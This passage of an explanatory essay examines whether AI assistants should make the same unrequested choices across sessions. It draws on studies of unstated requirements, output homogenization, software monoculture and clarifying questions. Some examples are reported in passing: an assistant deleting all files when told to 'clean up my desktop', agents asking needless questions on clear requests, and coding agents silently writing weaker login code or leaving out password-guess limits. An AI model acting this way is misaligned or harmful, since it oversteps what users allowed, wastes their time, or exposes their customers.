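So the argument applies mainly to work where that guide is missing. Several agents may start on different parts at the same moment, or a company may keep the parts in separate repositories. Someone using a chat assistant without memory might ask for the chapters of a staff handbook on ten different days. Even in these cases, making the same choice each time a prompt is repeated would not be enough, because the sessions receive different requests. The assistant would have to make the same choice for "write the booking page" and "write the reminder emails", which is harder.

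### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Developers who build products on a language model also depend on its defaults, because they write standing instructions once and the model applies them to thousands of requests from other people. The model has to supply whatever the instructions omit. In the study introduced earlier, Yang and colleagues measured how well models did this.

The researchers compiled a list of requirements that developers might have. They took some from prompts that companies and individuals had published, and used GPT-4o to generate others from ways each task could go wrong and from mistakes smaller models had made. Three people then marked the requirements they considered important, and the researchers kept those that at least one person had marked. This left 60 requirements across the three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions.

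Each prompt stated half of a task's requirements, and the half varied so that every requirement appeared equally often. Short programs or a language model checked each answer against the full list of requirements. A person reviewed 1,095 of the language model's verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them.

In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. The models also met 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts without being told to, so the developers who wrote those prompts had included many instructions they did not need.

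The successes were fragile, as the first section reported. Compliance with unstated requirements varied more from prompt to prompt than with stated ones, and it fell sharply more often after updates. Part of the variation for stated requirements arose because some of them conflict. When the researchers excluded those, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 percentage points for stated requirements but stayed above 7 for unstated ones. After updates, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements.

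These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Yang and colleagues later added two tasks, health advice and lesson planning, and large drops after updates were again almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones (4.3% against 2.3%). They also report the same general results with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer reasoning model. In Amplifying's July 2026 test of coding agents, the most common answer had changed in six of 19 categories since February. Defaults therefore still change with newer models, though that test covered which tools the agents chose, not whether they met requirements.

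The study compared different prompts and different versions, so it offers little evidence about what happens when the same prompt runs twice. It also included no users. Yang and colleagues expect the problem to matter less to ordinary users, who write a request once and are content with one satisfactory answer. A developer has to get a satisfactory answer for everyone who uses the product.

### Testing and auditing

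A developer who wants to find out what a model does by default has to look at examples, and variation increases the number needed. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the number of examples, N, that a developer must inspect to discover a missing requirement with probability s:

N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − r·v·n)

Here r is the share of examples to which the requirement is relevant, v is how often the model violates it when it is relevant, and n is how often the developer notices a violation. For example, a visa reminder might matter for 20% of travel questions, and a model might omit it in half of those cases. A developer who notices every omission must read 29 examples to have a 95% chance of finding the problem. A model that always omits the reminder gives worse advice, but the developer needs to read only 14 examples to have the same chance of finding the problem.

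Variation also makes it harder to tell whether a change to the system has helped. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, warns in *Non-Deterministic Behaviour* that faults can appear and disappear between runs, and that teams may be unable to separate the effect of their own changes from a model's natural variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of 60,000 recorded runs, in which scores from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If an agent's score rises by three points after one run, the rise may therefore be due to natural variation.

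Consistent choices also make an assistant easier to audit. Suppose a bank uses an assistant to summarise loan applications, and an auditor wants to know whether an applicant's age affected the summary. The natural test is to change the age, leave everything else as it was and run the assistant again. If the summaries vary even when the application stays the same, the auditor can't tell from one comparison whether age caused a difference, and has to run both versions many times.

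Developers can do all of this with a variable assistant, but it takes more work. Repeated runs show how often a fault occurs, and a complete log shows what the assistant did in the case that went wrong, even if no one can reproduce it. Developers need to know how often the assistant makes each choice, but it doesn't have to make the same one every time.

Perfect repeatability could give testers false confidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved accuracy by a median of 7.5 points across the tasks tested. A team that always tests with one format would get the same reassuring result every time, and then a different result when a customer's request is formatted differently.

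### Equal treatment and occasion noise

FINOS gives the example of a customer-support assistant that answers one user's billing question clearly and gives another user an ambiguous or conflicting reply. The second user can complain both that the reply was poor and that the assistant treated someone in the same position better for no reason.

The same complaint is central to *Noise* (2021), a book on professional judgement by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They define noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. Some of it arises between people, as when one judge is harsher than another. *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, who may judge the same case differently on another day because of tiredness, mood or the preceding cases. A model that answers the same request differently in two independent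 sessions looks like a clear example, though the variation comes from random sampling rather than mood.

The book treats noise as a form of error, using a standard result from statistics:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose the correct price for an insurance policy is £1,000, and an underwriter quotes £900 on one day and £1,300 on another. The average quote is £1,100, so the bias is £100. Each quote is £200 from that average, so the noise is £200. The mean squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared, or 10,000 + 40,000 = 50,000, and most of it comes from noise. The low quote does not make up for the high one, because one customer pays too little and another too much.

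This calculation assumes there is a correct price. An assistant that writes the photo tool in Python on Monday and in Go on Tuesday has made no error on either day, because there is no correct language. The book sets aside matters of taste, in which people accept that judgements will differ. The harm from switching languages comes from a mismatch with something else the user has, such as their other scripts. Choosing a language is like choosing which side of the road to drive on, where either side works if everyone picks the same one. A user who asks once and never returns has no mismatch, so the choice does them no harm.

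Other unrequested choices have better and worse options, and for these the analogy holds. In the security tests described earlier, one of three identical Codex sessions wrote its own, weaker code to handle login tokens instead of using an established library. If three customers had given those same instructions, one would have received weaker protection by chance. This would be hard to defend as a fair lottery, because all three could have had the library.

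But removing noise does not remove bias. The agents in those tests omitted a limit on password guesses every time, so everyone got the same vulnerability. An assistant with a stable default can also misinterpret a request the same way every time.

Giving the same response to identical requests can also serve some people worse than others. Two users may type the same words when one of them cannot install Python on a work computer, so a Python script would help only the other. Identical answers matter most where an organisation owes people the same decision on the same facts, such as when it calculates a bill or decides who is eligible for something. The organisation usually already has a rule for these cases, and should give it to the assistant instead of relying on a default.

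### Why users can't simply specify more

If the user cares where the renamed photos go, they can say so. A clear instruction would settle the matter in every session, whatever the assistant's default. This works very well for a single requirement. In the study by Yang and colleagues, compliance was 98.7% when requirements were stated one at a time.

When a prompt stated 19 requirements together, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, a smaller open model. If failures were independent, a response with an 85% chance of meeting each requirement would meet all 19 less than 5% of the time. Some of the decline came from conflicting requirements. An explanation for people who know little about code is harder to write if it must also describe how the program handles errors. But compliance also fell where the researchers saw no obvious conflict. GPT-4o largely stopped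 using analogies and examples when that instruction was one of many.

Current models probably follow long lists better than these two did, so the exact percentages may not apply to them. But the researchers found a similar decline in their later tasks, from 95.0% with one requirement to 78.5% with 19. They also tried a list of 25 coding rules that developers had shared online. A small Qwen3 model building websites with the full list complied only 44% of the time on average. An automatic search for a better selection of rules cut the prompt by 72%, and compliance rose slightly, to 47%.

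Such a search works partly by deleting instructions to do what the model does anyway. Each of these deletions relies on a default that the next version of the model may not have. Developers can therefore keep their instructions short only if defaults are stable or if they keep testing the requirements they have left out. Yang and colleagues recommend such testing.

For ordinary users, the greater obstacle is that they don't know in advance what to specify. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 coding sessions, in which developers rarely set out the whole task at the start and refined their requests as they went. Someone who hasn't considered that two pictures might be taken in the same second can't write a rule for naming them. If the assistant names such pairs the same way every time, the user has to learn how it does so only once.

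## The case for letting choices vary

A stable default is easy to learn, but users it doesn't suit get it in every session. If the photo tool always puts the date in new file names, everyone who sorts pictures by place will be disappointed each time they use it.

Objections to making the same unrequested choices in every session come mostly from researchers who study how similar language models' answers are. *NoveltyBench* (2025), by Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, tests how many different good answers a model can give. Zhang and colleagues point out that if you ask five people for a joke, or for the best book of all time, you will very probably get five different answers. They think it is reasonable to expect the same of a language model, and they warn that a model with one fixed answer can end up imposing a single view on its users. Their case concerns requests that have many good answers,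 and they accept that medical and legal uses need consistency.

### One attempt or several

Suppose that 60% of the people who ask for a photo tool want dates in the file names (A) and 40% want places (B). Nobody says which, and the assistant can't tell. If it always chooses A, it satisfies 60% of them at the first attempt. If it instead chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, the share it satisfies is

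0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

The fixed default does better by eight percentage points. For people who take the first result, moving any probability from A to B makes the outcome worse.

Now let anyone who is disappointed start again in a new session, up to three sessions in all. The fixed default still satisfies 60%, because the people who want B get A three times. Under sampling, someone who wants A misses it three times with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, and someone who wants B misses it with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%. The share satisfied is

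0.6 × (1 − 0.4³) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6³) ≈ 0.88

All of this gain goes to the minority. Its chance of success rises from zero to 78%, while the majority's falls from 100% to 94%. Many people in the majority now need a second or third session to get what they used to get in the first.

The better policy therefore depends on what people do with a result they don't like. If each disappointed user tries again with probability p, up to the same limit of three sessions, sampling satisfies 0.52 + 0.24p + 0.115p² of them. That passes 60% when p is about 0.29, so sampling is better if more than three in ten disappointed people try again, provided a wasted session is only a minor inconvenience. Sampling also helps people who want to compare options. They see both versions in two sessions 48% of the time, whereas with a fixed default they see the same one twice.

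The argument holds only if the sessions are independent. If the user stays in the same conversation and says "not like that", the assistant can offer A first and B second, which satisfies everyone by the second attempt without any randomness.

Zhang and colleagues build willingness to continue into their scoring. They draw k answers to the same prompt and give the set a value of

(1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × u_i

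where u_i is the quality of answer i if it differs meaningfully from all the earlier ones, and zero if it repeats one of them. The patience p is the chance that the user asks for another answer after each one. At p = 0 only the first answer counts, which is how most tests score models. The researchers set p at 0.8 and drew ten answers to each prompt from 20 models of 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76 meaningfully different answers on average and GPT-4o gave 2.88, while Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, gave 6.74. The tiny model's answers were poor enough that its overall score was still below GPT-4o's. But within the two families whose sizes are public, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, the larger models did better when only one answer counted and lost more of their value as patience rose.

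The formula gives a repeated answer no value, which is right for someone collecting names for a horse but wrong for someone who asks twice to check whether the answer holds up. With most unrequested technical choices, people never ask again. They rarely rebuild a working tool to see whether the assistant would have picked another library, and they have no reason to retry if they haven't noticed that a choice was made. The relevant figure for those choices is therefore the 52%, not the 88%.

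### The Artificial Hivemind

For sampling to help the minority, the model must also choose their option reasonably often. If it chose A 95% of the time, someone who wanted B would have a 14% chance of getting it at least once in three sessions, and 66% of all users would be satisfied, little better than with a fixed default.

Models seem to concentrate this heavily on many open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,000 such requests from real chatbot conversations and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. It measured how alike two answers were by comparing their *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1. The average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, even at a temperature of 1.

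Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average. A user who is tired of one assistant's usual answer may therefore get the same answer from another.

In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. When plotted, the answers formed two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

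Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found it weaker than it looks. The original comparison was with pairs of answers to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher, since they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. They instead used pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original evidence did so two to three times as often, so some excess repetition remains, but much less than the first comparison implied.

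They also asked 15 newer models for 750 metaphors about time and had a language model label what each compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them. Other comparisons, such as pickpockets, glaciers and candles, were each much rarer. Of the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85% used the river, so two picked at random would both be about rivers 72% of the time.

Nobody knows whether people would do any better. Comparing time to a river goes back to Heraclitus, and a model that favours the comparison may be writing as people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected a language model had written most of the submissions and threw them out.

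*NoveltyBench* includes a small human comparison. Eight of its authors answered 100 of the prompts, and as a group they gave more varied answers than most of the models did. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its answers printed in the paper. But this compares one model with eight people, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, each person would probably name the same car if asked again.

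### Variety only where it is wanted

More variety is an improvement for riddles and a fault for arithmetic. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests by what would make two answers differ in a way that matters to the user. They call such differences *functional diversity*, as opposed to differences of wording. Their taxonomy has eight categories:

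| Kind of request | Example | What counts as a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing should differ |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll a six-sided die | Another result |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method, same result |
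| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Another strategy |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Other creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | Another point of view |

To check that these distinctions match what people notice, the researchers showed 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers to 22 annotators. Half of the annotators judged whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different. The other half judged the same thing but were also given the taxonomy's definition for that kind of request. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, so the taxonomy adds little that people don't already see.

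The taxonomy helps software much more than it helps human annotators. When three language models judged the pairs using its definitions, their judgments correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with those of annotators who worked without them. A score based on embeddings, like the one behind the Hivemind results, reached 0.78, and one based on shared vocabulary reached 0.63. The study is small, with 15 pairs for each kind of request, and it left out problems with a checkable solution because the annotators didn't know enough mathematics.

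In the sampling method based on the taxonomy, the model first decides which category a request belongs to. It is then given an added instruction about what should differ between answers, and either writes several at once or writes one and is asked for another. For a mathematics problem, the model is told that there is one correct result and that it should find a different way of reaching it. For a story, it is told to change the genre, theme or point of view.

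The researchers compared this with higher temperatures and with general requests for diversity, taking five answers to each prompt. On questions with one correct answer, the general methods produced about two different answers on average, at least one of which had to be wrong. With the two-step method, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet each kept to a single answer. On mathematics problems, general requests for diversity did not produce different ways of solving the problem, but the specific instruction produced two or three. Answers to open-ended requests also became more varied, with little loss of quality when judges scored each answer against a checklist written for that prompt. Sorting the requests is the method's weak point, since commercial models put about 85% in the right category but the small open models managed only about half.

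All of this variety appears within one session. To vary its choices between sessions, an assistant would have to list several answers and draw one at random, a step Jain and colleagues suggest. If it listed Python, TypeScript and Go for the photo tool and gave each an equal chance, the chance that two sessions choose the same language would fall from 54% in the 70/20/10 example to 33%.

Unrequested technical choices can fall into three categories where the taxonomy treats variety as desirable. Choosing a language for the photo tool resembles answering a question with several correct answers, because a script in any of the three languages can pass the same tests. Laying out a larger program is an open-ended design problem, and "i need a database, what should i use" is a request for advice.

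For many defaults, the taxonomy would wrongly count variation as a gain. Annotators comparing a Python script with a Go program would probably call them meaningfully different, but the user receives only one of them, and its value depends on things outside the comparison, such as which language their other scripts are in. The taxonomy also gives one label to a whole request, while a request for software leaves many choices open. An assistant might reasonably vary the colours of a booking page, but it should not vary whether the page limits how fast someone can guess passwords, because a limit is plainly better. A workable version for coding agents would have to label each choice separately and add a category for choices that have several acceptable answers but should match what is already there.

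### When everyone gets the same component

Some harms of a shared default don't show up in any single user's result. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *algorithmic monoculture* for when one algorithm, or several similar ones, guides the decisions of many separate organisations. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a monoculture can do harm even without a shock like crop disease. When several employers screen applicants with the same algorithm, their hiring as a group can get worse, even if that algorithm is more accurate than what each would have used alone.

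Most programs use libraries written by other people, and the usual worry in software is that a flaw in one library is a flaw in every program that includes it. When a model writes the code, it often picks the libraries and their versions without the developer deciding anything. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) describes how models that settle on a few popular versions with known security flaws could spread the same flaws to every project that adopts their code.

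Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, looked for this kind of convergence in 61,565 finished programs that people had submitted to Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Many of the programs set a random seed, which can be almost any number. Programmers have long favoured 42, after a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 was rising slowly before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, then rose much faster, reaching 91.9% by May 2026. Variable names and data-loading routines also grew more alike, but the overall approaches to the problems did not.

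Burtch's explanation is that people specify the method they want and leave the rest to the assistant, so methods stay diverse while the other choices converge on common defaults. Kaggle rewards people for doing something different, so approaches may well converge more in routine work, where nobody minds how a problem is solved.

Randomness between runs does little to spread risk if the assistant already picks the same option most of the time. GitHub Actions, for example, made up about 94% of Claude Code's picks for automatic testing. If 1,000 new projects chose in those proportions, about 940 would depend on the same service. A perfectly consistent assistant would raise that to 1,000, so the existing randomness leads only about 60 projects to use something else. Spreading the risk would require several options that each have a substantial share.

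Spreading choices more evenly changes the size of failures more than their total. Suppose ten equally good libraries each have an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If 1,000 projects all use the same library, there is a 1% chance that all of them are exposed. If the projects are spread evenly, each flaw exposes only 100, but the chance of at least one flaw is nearly 10%. Either way, the expected number of exposed projects is ten a year. Society may still prefer the even spread, since a hundred broken booking systems are easier to cope with than a thousand. A company with ten programs of its own has the opposite interest, because if each uses a different library, it has ten libraries to watch. Fewer people may also be looking for flaws in the less popular libraries.

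Sampling could matter more over a longer period. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) proposes that coding assistants make popular tools more popular because the models learned from public code in which those tools were already common. If later models learn from code that earlier ones wrote, how the earlier models choose affects what the later ones learn. For example, a model that samples Python 70% of the time writes 30% of its new code in other languages, while a model that always picks the most probable language writes all of it in Python.

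Some dependencies also appear to vary a great deal already. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) reports that when one agent repeated a task, it never listed the same required packages in every run, for any task or language tested. A complete list is much less likely to match than a single choice, so most of the runs could still have used the same main library. That kind of variation makes software harder to install but doesn't protect anyone from a flaw in a package they all use.

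### Lotteries between equal options

Monoculture in hiring also increases what *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) calls *outcome homogenization*, the extent to which the same individuals or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software can apply elsewhere, but that doesn't help if every other employer uses the same software.

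Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for lotteries partly on grounds of fairness, drawing on the philosopher John Broome. If two patients need the only available kidney and are alike in every relevant way, each has a claim to it, and giving it to one of them by a fixed rule overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives both a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. He argues that chances should be proportional to the strength of the claims, because if equal claims deserve equal chances, it would be strange for a slightly weaker claim to deserve none.

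The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when some people's claims are much stronger than others'. Jain, Creel and Wilson adapt the objection to a patient with a 99% chance of survival who loses the draw to one with a 1% chance. They propose holding the lottery only among people near the cut-off. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, this partial lottery led to a drop of over 20% in the share of people rejected by every decision-maker, and a drop of about 2% in the expected quality of the selection. Jain, Creel and Wilson would not randomise criminal verdicts, because a trial should establish whether the defendant did what the prosecution alleges, not how the defendant compares with others.

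The argument, applied to defaults, explains why the 60/40 example is unsettling. The 40% of users who want B have no chance of a good first result under a fixed default. Sampling in proportion to preferences gives them a 40% chance, much as Broome's weighted lottery would. Hooker's objection also applies, since nobody should draw lots over whether the photo tool overwrites the only copy of a picture.

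But the analogy is weak because kidneys are scarce, so someone has to go without, while the assistant could give every user the file name they want, with or without a place in it, if it knew which one that was. A lottery doesn't supply that information. Sampling file names also creates a loss for users in the majority, who used to get their preferred version every time and now get it in 60% of first attempts.

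### Can users ask for variety?

The obvious objection is that people who want something different can ask for it, and this works well within the same conversation. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro produce eight answers to each of 100 prompts. When they kept the earlier answers in view and asked for a different one each time, all three models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers.

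General instructions to be original increased variety much less. A standing instruction to give each user a novel answer barely raised it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried requests such as one for a metaphor "that avoids clichés". The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that had an identifiable idea, but the number of different ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

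Asking a model to be unpredictable can make its answers more alike. In *You can't ask an LLM to be "more random"*, Browne (2026) describes asking GPT-4o for a completely random word 600 times. It answered "quokka" 155 times. When the prompt asked for a random word that the user wouldn't be able to predict, it answered "quokka" 355 times. Browne's company, Springboards, sells a product designed to give more varied answers, and GPT-4o is an old model. But the effect is plausible in newer models too, because everyone who asks for something unexpected sends much the same request, and that request has its own most likely answer.

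Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025) acknowledges that without guidance, a model will nearly always build a landing page with the Inter font and a purple gradient on white. Telling Claude to avoid Inter helps immediately, but the model then tends to settle on another default, such as the font Space Grotesk, which one of Anthropic's own sample prompts lists as a good choice. Anthropic's longer prompt also tells the model to avoid this habit. Users who follow the advice get fresher pages, but those pages may still look alike.

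So the reply works for someone who has seen one answer and wants another, but it doesn't help a user who doesn't know that alternatives exist. It also can't prevent monoculture, since individual users have little reason to ask for a less common library for everyone else's sake.

### Variation and adaptation

Much of the case for variety starts from people wanting different things, but random variation is a crude way to serve them. In the 60/40 example, any clue that lets the assistant guess a user's preference correctly more than 60% of the time will make its first attempt right more often than the fixed default would, and the gain over sampling is larger. One such clue is a folder of pictures already named "Lisbon 1" and "Lisbon 2". An assistant that follows such clues will vary its choices between people but stay consistent for each person.

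A log of the assistant's choices could look the same whether it adapts to each user or draws at random, with 60% of users getting dates and 40% getting places. If it adapts perfectly, everyone gets what they want, but if it draws at random, 48% do not. Measuring variety across users therefore can't show whether they are well served.

When there are no clues, an assistant that remembers its users could still pick a default at random for each user and keep it in every later session. Choices across all users would be as mixed as under ordinary sampling, which is what matters for monoculture, and each person would have only one default to learn. But the first result would still suit only 52% of people. Starting a new session would no longer help the rest, who would have to tell the assistant what they wanted and rely on it to remember.

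## The case for a fixed rule on when to ask, state an assumption or choose

Neither a fixed default nor random sampling gives everyone the file names they want on the first try. Asking "dates or places?" would give nearly everyone the names they want, but everyone would have to answer, including people who don't care.

A third position is that the assistant's choices may differ between sessions, but it should handle the same kind of gap in a request the same way every time. It might write the photo tool in Python in one folder and in TypeScript in another. But it would always check with the user before making an irreversible change to the original pictures, and it would never ask what to name a temporary folder. Users couldn't predict every choice, but they would know which ones the assistant would ask about.

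An assistant can respond to a gap in a request in four ways. It can ask and wait for the answer, which takes the user's attention before there is anything to look at. It can choose and say so, for example by noting that it used the date each picture was taken. The note takes a few seconds to read, but it protects only the people who read it. The assistant can also offer alternatives, such as a preview of the same ten pictures named both ways, which helps people who can't say what they want until they see it. Or it can choose silently, which causes no trouble when the guess is right, but when it is wrong the user may not find out until something else breaks.

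### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule can decide between asking and choosing. Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong, L the time the user loses if it is, and c the time a question takes. The assistant should ask when

p × L > c

Suppose the assistant isn't sure whether "my photos" includes the subfolders. It estimates a 40% chance of guessing wrong, which would waste 30 minutes of the user's time. The expected loss is 0.4 × 30 = 12 minutes and a question takes one minute, so it should ask. It also has to decide whether to use hyphens or underscores in the file names. There is a 2% chance that the user will object, and changing the names would take two minutes. The expected loss is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 minutes, which is 1/25 of the time a question takes, so the assistant should choose without asking.

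The rule comes from decision theory, where the *value of information* is how much someone can expect a decision to improve if they learn a fact first. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has an agent weigh that gain against the mental effort a question demands of the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with gains of up to 1.36 points of utility where questions demanded a lot of effort.

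Some older methods use a fixed confidence threshold, which ignores the stakes. An assistant that asks whenever it is less than 90% sure would ask about hyphens when it is 85% sure, but delete a folder of originals without asking when it is 95% sure.

A question is also worthless if every possible answer leads to the same action. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a test based on this idea. The agent has to make a plan from a brief and a set of records, while an operator knows facts that appear in neither. Each task is an optimisation problem, so a program can calculate how much worse the plan could turn out if a given fact stayed unknown. Some facts don't change the best plan and serve as a control to detect agents that ask about everything. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so "is there anything else I should know?" goes unanswered. The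 test also compares the results with those of agents given all the facts, to separate poor questioning from poor planning.

### Mistakes that users can undo

Because the rule multiplies the chance of a mistake by its cost, halving either one has the same effect. The cost also determines how sure the assistant has to be before it can skip a one-minute question:

| Time lost if the guess is wrong | Ask if the chance of a wrong guess is above |
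|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 3.3% |
| 10 hours | 0.17% |

If restoring overwritten pictures from a backup takes ten hours, a 2% chance of a wrong guess means an expected loss of 12 minutes. That is the same as in the folder example, even though the assistant is 98% sure here. If there is no backup, the loss may be impossible to measure in minutes.

The assistant can often make a wrong choice easier to correct. If it makes renamed copies and leaves the originals alone, a user who wanted the originals renamed only has to delete the old files. In such cases, choosing the reversible option and telling the user is better than asking.

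A stated assumption also lowers the cost, because the user can catch a mistake early. In the folder example, someone who reads the note at once and objects might lose two minutes instead of 30. The expected loss falls to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 minutes, slightly less than the cost of a question. But if one user in ten misses the note, the average rises to

0.4 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30) = 1.92 minutes

and asking is better again.

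The calculation applies when the assistant doesn't fully know what the user wants. It is a poor guide when one option is plainly better, as with the missing limit on password guesses in the security tests. Asking whether to include a limit would take a minute of the user's time for a decision the assistant should have made correctly by itself. A wrong answer would also harm the user's customers, who weren't consulted.

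### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the heading "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" from the February 2025 version. This instruction was a guideline, the weakest kind in the document, and context could override it. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." To prevent such mistakes, the assistant should "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions" and ask where appropriate.

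The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German account of the changes, says the model should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive or when an action would be costly. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. Under the decision rule, the agent should also ask, because although most such changes are probably innocent, a payment to the wrong account can be hard to recover.

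Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should also cover the different readings of an ambiguous question where it can. The Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model substitutes its own judgement for the person's. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give no guidance on hard cases. The invoice example has this weakness, because few people would want the agent to pay without checking.

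Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. It says that clear rules are predictable and make violations easier to identify, but can lead to poor results in situations nobody foresaw. It accepts that relying on judgement comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability", and says rules make most sense in a few circumstances, such as when errors would have severe consequences. For the photo tool, that would suggest a firm rule against overwriting originals without permission, while leaving the choice between Python and Go to the assistant's judgement.

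Askell and Carlsmith also worry that training a model on narrow rules can change how it understands itself. A model that must always recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. A model that must ask about every gap in a request might learn something similar.

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to weigh requests dependably, while leaving room for different choices in different circumstances. Neither aim sets a standard for agreement between sessions. KIberblick's account of OpenAI's Model Spec mentions no requirement that two sessions make the same choice given the same request. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to have the values and wisdom to behave well "across all circumstances", but when they weigh rules against judgement, they treat predictability as one benefit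 to trade off against others. KIberblick also quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so the published guidance is weak evidence of how often those models ask.

### Do assistants ask when they should?

In Ong and Vikati's February 2026 study, Claude Code asked a clarifying question in 5.6% of its responses to open-ended requests. The study did not measure how much trouble the wrong tool would have caused each user, so we can't tell from it whether Claude Code should have asked more often.

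*CONTRA* (2026) reports that when the model decides for itself whether to ask, coding agents often miss necessary questions and may also ask about things the requirements already settle. Its method keeps only questions whose answers would change what the program does, and uses each answer to pick the next question or stop. It was tested with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a limit of five questions per task. With all four, it beat three other methods on a score that penalizes both missed and needless questions.

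Needless questions are easy to overlook because an agent can do well on a test of only vague requests by asking every time. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to judge when a question is worthwhile, used both vague and clear requests. The trained agent asked questions on 85.6% of the vague requests and made the right decision on 83.95% of all requests. If both figures count the same decisions, the agent must have asked needlessly on more than 16% of the clear requests, because its accuracy was lower overall than on the vague ones. Even so, it had the highest accuracy of the methods compared. Some of the others asked at similar rates but differed substantially in accuracy.

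*ClarEval* (2026) tests assistants under conditions far from ordinary use. It takes clear programming problems and makes them ambiguous by leaving something out, removing a constraint or replacing precise words with vague ones. One of its rewriting instructions is to make sure that nobody could write the code correctly without asking. It also tells the assistant to ask if a request is ambiguous. This can measure how well a model asks when a question is essential and expected. Many gaps in real requests are minor, like the choice between hyphens and underscores, and a test needs plenty of those to catch an assistant that asks too much.

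An agent that doesn't ask about a gap in a request may have judged it too small to mention or may not have noticed it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines agents that research a topic and write a long answer, and sorts their responses into three groups: those that ask, those that state an assumption and go ahead, and those that show no sign of recognising a gap. A sensible silent choice would fall into the last group along with an oversight, because the two look the same in the response.

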